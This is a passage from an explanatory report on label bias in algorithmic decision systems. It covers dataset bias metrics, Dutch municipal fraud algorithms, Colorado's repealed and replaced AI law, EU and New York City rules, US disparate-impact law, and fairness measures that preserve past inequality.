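If investigators judge non-Dutch people more harshly, they will do so in a random sample too. The strongest check would therefore be for the city to pick people at random, collect the same evidence about each of them, and have experts who don't know the people's identities decide on the labels.

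### Data bias profiles

Most organisations will not do all this for every dataset, so a quick way to find the datasets that need it would be useful. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a short set of measurements that a developer can publish with a dataset. Calculating it requires only the data and a column for the protected characteristic.

The profile has three numbers. The first, representation difference, is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. If the shares are 80% and 20%, the difference is 0.6. The measure of proxies is the score from the proxy test.

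The measure of label bias is called separation difference. The developer trains a model on the existing labels and checks how well it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones. "Positive" here means the better outcome, such as getting a loan. Write A+ for advantaged people with positive labels, D− for disadvantaged people with negative labels, and so on. P(A+ > D−) is then the chance that a random member of the first group gets a higher score than a random member of the second. The measure is

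SD = ½ [P(A+ > D−) − P(D+ > A−) + P(A+ > A−) − P(D+ > D−)].

The idea is that false negative labels make it harder for the model to recognise the disadvantaged group's positive cases. Rearranging the terms makes this clearer:

SD = ½ [P(A+ > A−) − P(D+ > A−)] + ½ [P(A+ > D−) − P(D+ > D−)].

Each bracket compares the two groups' positive cases against the same negative cases. SD is therefore above zero when the model tends to score advantaged people with positive labels higher than disadvantaged people with positive labels. For example, if the four probabilities in the rearranged formula are 0.85, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80, SD is 0.125.

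To test the profile, the researchers removed records, switched labels or added an artificial proxy, and recalculated all the measures each time. Each measure generally rose with the kind of bias it was meant to detect and changed little with the others. The exception was separation difference, which barely changed when they switched labels in the COMPAS data.

Their experiments also suggest that label bias deserves the most attention. Switching one in five of the disadvantaged group's positive labels widened the gap in correct identifications from 1 point to 9 for chest X-rays, and from 9 to 16 for photographs of skin conditions. Switching all of them widened the gap to 48 and 28 points respectively. For COMPAS, the gap rose from 17 to 21 points and then fell to 15, but neither change was statistically significant.

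The profile can help a developer choose a remedy. When marital status was the protected characteristic, the profile of the income data showed strong proxies and considerable label bias. Removing the feature most closely correlated with marital status made the model much fairer. The same step had almost no effect in an employment dataset with weak proxies and little label bias.

This is promising as a warning system, but it can't yet be used to certify that a dataset is fair. Ceccon and colleagues set no threshold for how much bias is too much, and they handle only two groups at a time. In their experiments, they also treat each dataset's original labels as correct, which is doubtful for rearrests. They recommend that developers look for several possible labels and compare them. If good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they suggest using those data to test the model rather than train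 it.

### What the data alone cannot settle

A high separation difference can also occur when every label is correct. If the positive outcome really is less common in one group, and the features reveal who belongs to that group, the model will tend to give lower scores to that group's positive cases. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

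A short calculation shows why. Let t be the true violation rate in a group, and f the share of blameless people whom investigators wrongly labelled. If they caught every real violation, the rate in the records is

recorded rate = t + (1 − t) × f.

Suppose the records show a rate of 30% for non-Dutch people. That fits a true rate of 30% with no wrong labels. It fits a true rate of 20% equally well if investigators wrongly labelled one in eight blameless people, because 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30. More records would make the 30% more precise but would not help anyone choose between the two explanations. More features would not help either, because the same problem exists for every combination of them.

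An auditor can get an answer by assuming, for example, that the true rate is the same for Dutch and non-Dutch people who are otherwise alike. If the Dutch rate is 20% and the labels for Dutch people are correct, f must then be 12.5%. But people usually disagree about whether the groups do behave alike, so this assumption will persuade few who doubted the result.

Independently checking some cases gives a better estimate of f. Suppose outside experts establish that 200 non-Dutch people did nothing wrong, and 25 of them have a "violation" label. Then f is 12.5%, and the true rate works out at 20%. This assumes that investigators made mistakes about other blameless people equally often, which is more plausible if the experts choose the 200 at random.

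Automated methods for finding wrong labels rely on another assumption, that the errors look out of place. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests an audit for systems that outline objects in images, such as skin lesions. Without access to correct outlines, the audit identified which subgroup's labels had more errors and the direction of those errors. It also detected a raised error rate in real skin images to which the researchers had added no bias.

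But the method works only when the wrong labels can be distinguished from the real pattern in the images. It is effective for moderate bias, when the errors are systematic but do not affect the whole group. The paper therefore treats its measurements as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of how many labels are wrong. It also recommends confirming the bias directly with a small set of clean labels.

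*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* has the same limitation. Its method traces a model's mistakes back to suspect training cases, and its experiments used handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Anyone can see that a "3" labelled as an "8" is wrong, but a welfare file wrongly labelled "violation" may look exactly like hundreds of others if investigators treated all of them too harshly. The method would be much more useful with test cases whose labels had been independently checked, because it would then be tracing real mistakes.

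### Missing data on ethnicity

Almost all these methods require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Under European privacy law, organisations may not process data on ethnicity unless they have a strong justification. Lighthouse Reports therefore used language as a stand-in, although some migrants speak good Dutch and some people born in the Netherlands have low literacy.

Estimating ethnicity from names or addresses makes a gap between ethnic groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are equally large and the estimate is right for 80% of people in each. A true difference of 10 percentage points in their violation rates will then appear as 6 points, because a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other one. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this, but the corrected figure is less certain.

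City staff can run outsiders' tests, as in Amsterdam, if the city cooperates, but they can run a test by ethnicity only if they have some record of people's ethnicity.

### What Dutch municipalities disclosed

Most outsiders don't have access even to the assessments that cities write for themselves. For *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) requested these assessments from the ten largest Dutch municipalities. The requests covered risk profiling and fraud detection in social services and enforcement since January 2022. By law, the cities had four weeks to answer, with a possible two-week extension.

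Only Nijmegen sent its decision and documents on time. Groningen followed within weeks, and Amsterdam and Utrecht were three to four months late but released by far the most documents. Breda and The Hague had sent nothing after more than six months. Rotterdam did not reply, even to a formal warning, but published some documents without comment seven months after the request.

Almere and Eindhoven said they had no such algorithms, although Eindhoven had first called the request too large. Tilburg used such algorithms but had no assessments of them. Bagchi could study documents from four cities about eleven algorithms. Seven were used to detect rule-breaking, and four were meant to help people, for example by spotting debts early.

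A national register of algorithms fills few of the gaps. It listed 1,074 algorithms in September 2025, but registration is voluntary. The municipality of Breda had registered none, even though journalists had found that it searched poor neighbourhoods for fraud by combining data without a legal basis.

Even with the assessments, an auditor might not have been able to answer the main questions. According to Bagchi, privacy law requires them to cover how the algorithm works, its purpose and legal basis, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and what risks it poses. A city can cover all of that without recording who made the training labels. Some of the cities had also analysed their algorithms for bias, but they hardly ever tested whether an algorithm achieved its aims.

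According to the documents, 95% of welfare applications in Amsterdam were unclear or incomplete. Bagchi asks why the city did not fix that problem first, since it might then have needed no algorithm. This figure is also a reason to be careful with any label that records mistakes in applications, because many of those mistakes may be due more to the form than to the people who filled it in.

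## Laws that grant appeals and laws that require checks of the data

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required developers of AI systems to look for bias in their training data, but it never took effect. The law that replaces it on 1 January 2027 covers much the same kinds of decisions, but mainly gives people rights after a bad decision.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, a duty restated in a later bill to amend the act. Discrimination included unlawful unequal effects that nobody had intended. Developers also had to tell customers how they had checked their data sources for suitability and possible bias.

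Organisations that used such a system had to have a risk-management programme. They also had to assess the system's impact when they first used it, every year after that, and, as Liu notes, within 90 days of any substantial modification. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Under this act, the company behind a score like the American hospital's would have had to explain why medical spending was suitable data for predicting patients' needs. But the company could have replied that the whole industry used spending, and the act did not specifically require anyone to compare the label with a second measure of health. The state never implemented the act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so nobody knows how strictly it would have read "reasonable care".

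### The law that replaces it

Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, as Lieberman (2026) explains in *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*.

| | 2024 act | Law from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Care to prevent discrimination | Required | No separate duty |
| Training data | Developer documents how it checked for bias | Developer describes categories of data, "to the extent known" |
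| Impact assessment | At first use, yearly and after major changes | None |
| After a bad decision | Reasons, correction, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction, review |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines human review fairly strictly. The reviewer needs training, the authority to overturn the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. They must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply default to that output. As written, these requirements deal with Zuiderveen Borgesius's worry about rubber-stamping.

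The Colorado Department of Law's first draft of the detailed rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require more specific explanations. A company could not just refer to its "internal standards". If a risk score was a main reason for a decision, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant learns that a landlord doubled the deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on rental history and credit score. The state published a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and must adopt final rules by 1 January.

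### What a person cannot correct

Suppose a company in Denver scores job applicants with a model trained on managers' past ratings of their staff, and the managers underrated women. Naomi, an applicant, needs a score of 60 and gets 52. The company tells her the score and explains that it depends on her work history and a skills test. She can have an error in her file corrected, such as three years of experience listed instead of five, but she has nothing to correct if the file is accurate.

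The statute's right to correction does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Naomi's 52 is both a score and a prediction. The managers' ratings are opinions, and they concern other people. Even a woman whom those managers had underrated could not use this right to fix the training data, because the right covers only data used in a decision that went against the person asking, and her old rating would still be an opinion.

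The exclusion has a good reason: without it, anyone could demand a better score, and nobody yet knows the correct value of a prediction about next year. But its wording also covers many of the labels that have caused trouble, such as the selectors' choices at St George's and Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" label. Correcting records of medical bills and arrests would seldom help either, because most of them are accurate.

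Human review offers Naomi more, because the reviewer could look at her references and past work and put her through despite her score. But the old labels would stay in use, as in Lena's case.

The new law also gives developers less reason to examine their labels. They must disclose "known limitations", so a developer who tests the managers' ratings and finds bias has to tell customers, while one who never tests them has no known bias to disclose and can describe the training data as "performance ratings". The 2024 act covered foreseeable risks as well as known ones, so developers had a weaker excuse for not knowing about the bias.

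The new law does not apply to many systems. It excludes activities related to fraud prevention, which could include models like those in Amsterdam and Rotterdam. Hospitals are largely exempt, so a patient like Denise would get only a general notice that the hospital uses "advanced technologies". The law also does not cover policing, bail or property tax.

### The case for the narrower law

Polis had doubts about the 2024 act when he signed it and warned of a "complex compliance regime". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes strong opposition from industry and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, after which the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. A working group that Polis had set up unanimously recommended the changes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records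 that the replacement bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the federal Justice Department also moved to join xAI's suit, which argues that parts of the 2024 act violate the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. EPIC objects that the new law removes important testing duties and exempts many of the industries most likely to use these systems.

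The supporters are right that the old duty was uncertain. Researchers have not agreed how much label bias is too much, and a company without data on ethnicity cannot run most of the tests, so it would have been hard for a company to know when it had taken reasonable care. But the legislature could have kept a smaller, clearer duty, such as recording who made the labels, under what instructions, and how the developer had compared them with the target. That would cost much less than a full audit.

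Some businesses consider even the remaining duties too heavy. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks the state to wait at least twelve months between publishing the final rules and applying them. He also criticises the state for not estimating what compliance will cost.

Naomi can still sue under ordinary anti-discrimination law, and the company cannot defend itself by pointing out that it used an automated system. The court can divide the fault between the company and the developer, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. But the new law gives her no additional right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its rules on explanation, correction and review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days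 to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time post to do this work.

Connecticut's new law on employment decisions also rules out automation as a defence, and it lets courts count an employer's anti-bias testing in the employer's favour, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). This gives employers a reason to look for bias before anyone complains. Colorado's law has no such provision on testing.

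### The European Union's two laws

The European Union grants the right to contest a decision in one law and imposes the duty to examine data in another. The right to contest comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, so a company can avoid it by having a person genuinely make the decision.

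In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the right in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It ruled that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Stewart points out that the court did not address whether people may test the system that produced the score, and argues that Article 22 in practice gives people only explanations.

Article 10 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit, education, public benefits and policing. It requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. They must also consider where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what they are supposed to measure. A developer who used medical spending as a label for need would therefore have to state that assumption. Neither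 of Colorado's laws addresses the mismatch between a label and what it is meant to measure as clearly.

Under strict conditions, Article 10 also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. This could remove one obstacle that auditors faced in the Netherlands. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

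The weakness of these checks is that developers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses outside biometrics. A developer that trusts the labels in its data could complete the paperwork without testing them, and a refused applicant has no right to see how the data was examined.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare. EU bodies reached a political agreement to postpone the rules in May 2026, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Europeans have therefore had a right to contest automated decisions for years, without a matching duty on developers to examine the training data for bias.

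### New York City's annual audit

Since 2023, employers in New York City may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested its results for bias within the past year. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. If the tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to stop using a tool with a low one.

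An audit like this might well have exposed the program at St George's years before Joe Collier discovered it by chance. It would not have found the problem with the hospital score, because that score selected a larger share of Black patients than of white ones. In Naomi's case, the employer could tell from a ratio of 0.67 that something might be wrong, but not whether the managers had underrated women.

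Stewart notes that an applicant cannot use a figure for the whole group to contest her own rejection. The figure could still help her decide whether to consult a lawyer, but an explanation of her own score would not.

An annual audit can also miss changes between audits, such as the fairness drift in Cook County, so Liu wants auditors to recheck systems when the market changes rather than on a fixed schedule. None of these laws requires this. The AI Act requires a new assessment only if the developer substantially modifies the system. It also requires developers to keep collecting performance data, but does not specify what should trigger a review.

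A court settlement can require more than a general audit law does. In 2024 a federal court approved a settlement in a case against SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. It requires a third party to validate any new screening score before the company uses it. How much this protects tenants depends on what the validator compares the score with, because a score that copies landlords' past decisions will pass if those decisions are the standard.

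### Unequal effects under US federal law

Disparate impact law fits biased labels best within American discrimination law, because a claimant does not have to prove intent. In employment cases, the claimant first shows that a practice selects one group less often. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. A company like Naomi's would have to defend its use of the managers' ratings, which no individual appeal would require.

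Federal agencies have been abandoning this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules, which cover federally funded programmes. The health department and the CFPB followed in July 2026.

These changes matter most where only an agency could act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over unintended unequal effects, so a patient in Denise's position depended on the health department to act.

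The change is smaller in employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the law on race and sex discrimination at work in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Job applicants can still bring their own cases, as Derek Mobley has done against Workday. But they have to pay for the investigation a regulator might have carried out, and they need data on many other applicants.

### Evidence in 168 legal cases

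Stewart's survey indicates how much such data could matter. It covers cases from 2012 to 2025 in 19 countries, on subjects including jobs, credit, housing, health care and online platforms. Stewart recorded how much evidence about the system the complainants had obtained and whether they won. A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Evidence obtained | Won | Lost | Still open |
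|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

The earlier figures, 101 wins in 109 cases with evidence and 1 in 11 without, count only resolved cases. The one win without evidence concerned California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits on suspicion of fraud. The agency reversed course after public and political pressure, so even that win did not come from an individual challenge.

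The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. People with evidence won 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

Selection could explain much of the gap in outcomes between people with and without evidence. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. People who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, so it never counts as a loss. Companies that fear what the evidence will reveal often settle. Government agencies and large public-interest groups had evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, and even without it they would probably have done better than a person acting alone.

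The group without evidence is also tiny, with 1 win in 11 cases, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. Another 17 such cases are still open, and if half of them are won, the rate will rise to about a third.

Stewart coded every case alone. Two weeks later he recoded 50 of them and gave the same answer about evidence in 47, which shows he was consistent but not that another researcher would agree. He coded doubtful cases as having partial evidence if the complainants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which may have moved some of the stronger cases into the group with evidence. His tables also show slightly different numbers of losses.

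Six of the eight cases that failed despite evidence were against online platforms. An American law known as Section 230 protects these companies from liability for what their users post.

In Stewart's example of the right to test a system before going to court, an employer's model gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. People would get up to 50 such tests, and the company would not have to reveal its training data.

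This would be considerably better than Colorado's explanation, because Maria chooses what to test and the employer has to answer. But like Lena, she could not use her tests to show whether the old labels were fair.

### Fairness tests that preserve past inequality

Checking a model for discrimination requires a measure of fairness, and some popular measures, such as comparisons of error rates between groups, rely on the old labels being correct. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls these measures "bias preserving". A "bias transforming" measure, such as a comparison of selection rates, does not depend on past outcomes having been right.

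Suppose half the applicants from each neighbourhood in Lena's invented city have high test scores and are therefore qualified, but the officials accepted 50% of applicants from North and 35% from South. A model that copied every decision would have no errors when tested against the records, so it would pass a test for equal error rates. A comparison of selection rates would give a ratio of 0.70 and flag the disparity.

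Wachter and colleagues argue that choosing the first kind of test can create a legal problem in Europe. They read EU non-discrimination law as aiming to reduce existing inequality as well as to stop new discrimination. If a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the organisation has to justify it, and matching the past does not automatically justify it. They recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people.

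Their main example is the algorithm that set school-leaving grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted each school's grades to fit the school's past results. Strong students at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved, and students from poorer families and ethnic minorities were more likely to attend such schools. The algorithm worked well when measured by how closely it reproduced past results.

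After a public outcry, the government used teachers' predicted grades instead. This removed the cap that a school's history had placed on its students, but not the unequal schooling behind that history. Wachter and colleagues also cite research showing that teachers' assessments can be biased by race and sex, so the replacement grades may have had label bias too.

The strongest reply is that past outcomes are sometimes a good measure of what a model is meant to predict. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 70 from the first and 50 from the second would repay. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve 70 and 50. To equalise the approval rates at 60%, it would have to refuse 10 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 10 in the second who would default. Those defaults would damage the borrowers' credit records and could leave the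 disadvantaged group worse off.

A company can also be unfair to individuals if it equalizes selection rates between groups by treating equally qualified people differently. In the United States, this could lead to a discrimination claim.

Wachter and colleagues' approach leaves some room for this reply, because an organisation may be able to justify unequal results. The bank could show that its labels record actual repayments and that its refusals prevent losses, though it would still have to deal with selective labels. Lena's city could not offer the same defence, because half the applicants from each neighbourhood were qualified.

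A regulator who saw only the selection rates would find a ratio of 0.70 in the city and 0.71 at the bank. A regulator who saw only error rates measured against the labels would find no errors in either case. To distinguish the two cases, the regulator would need evidence of who was qualified and who would have repaid.
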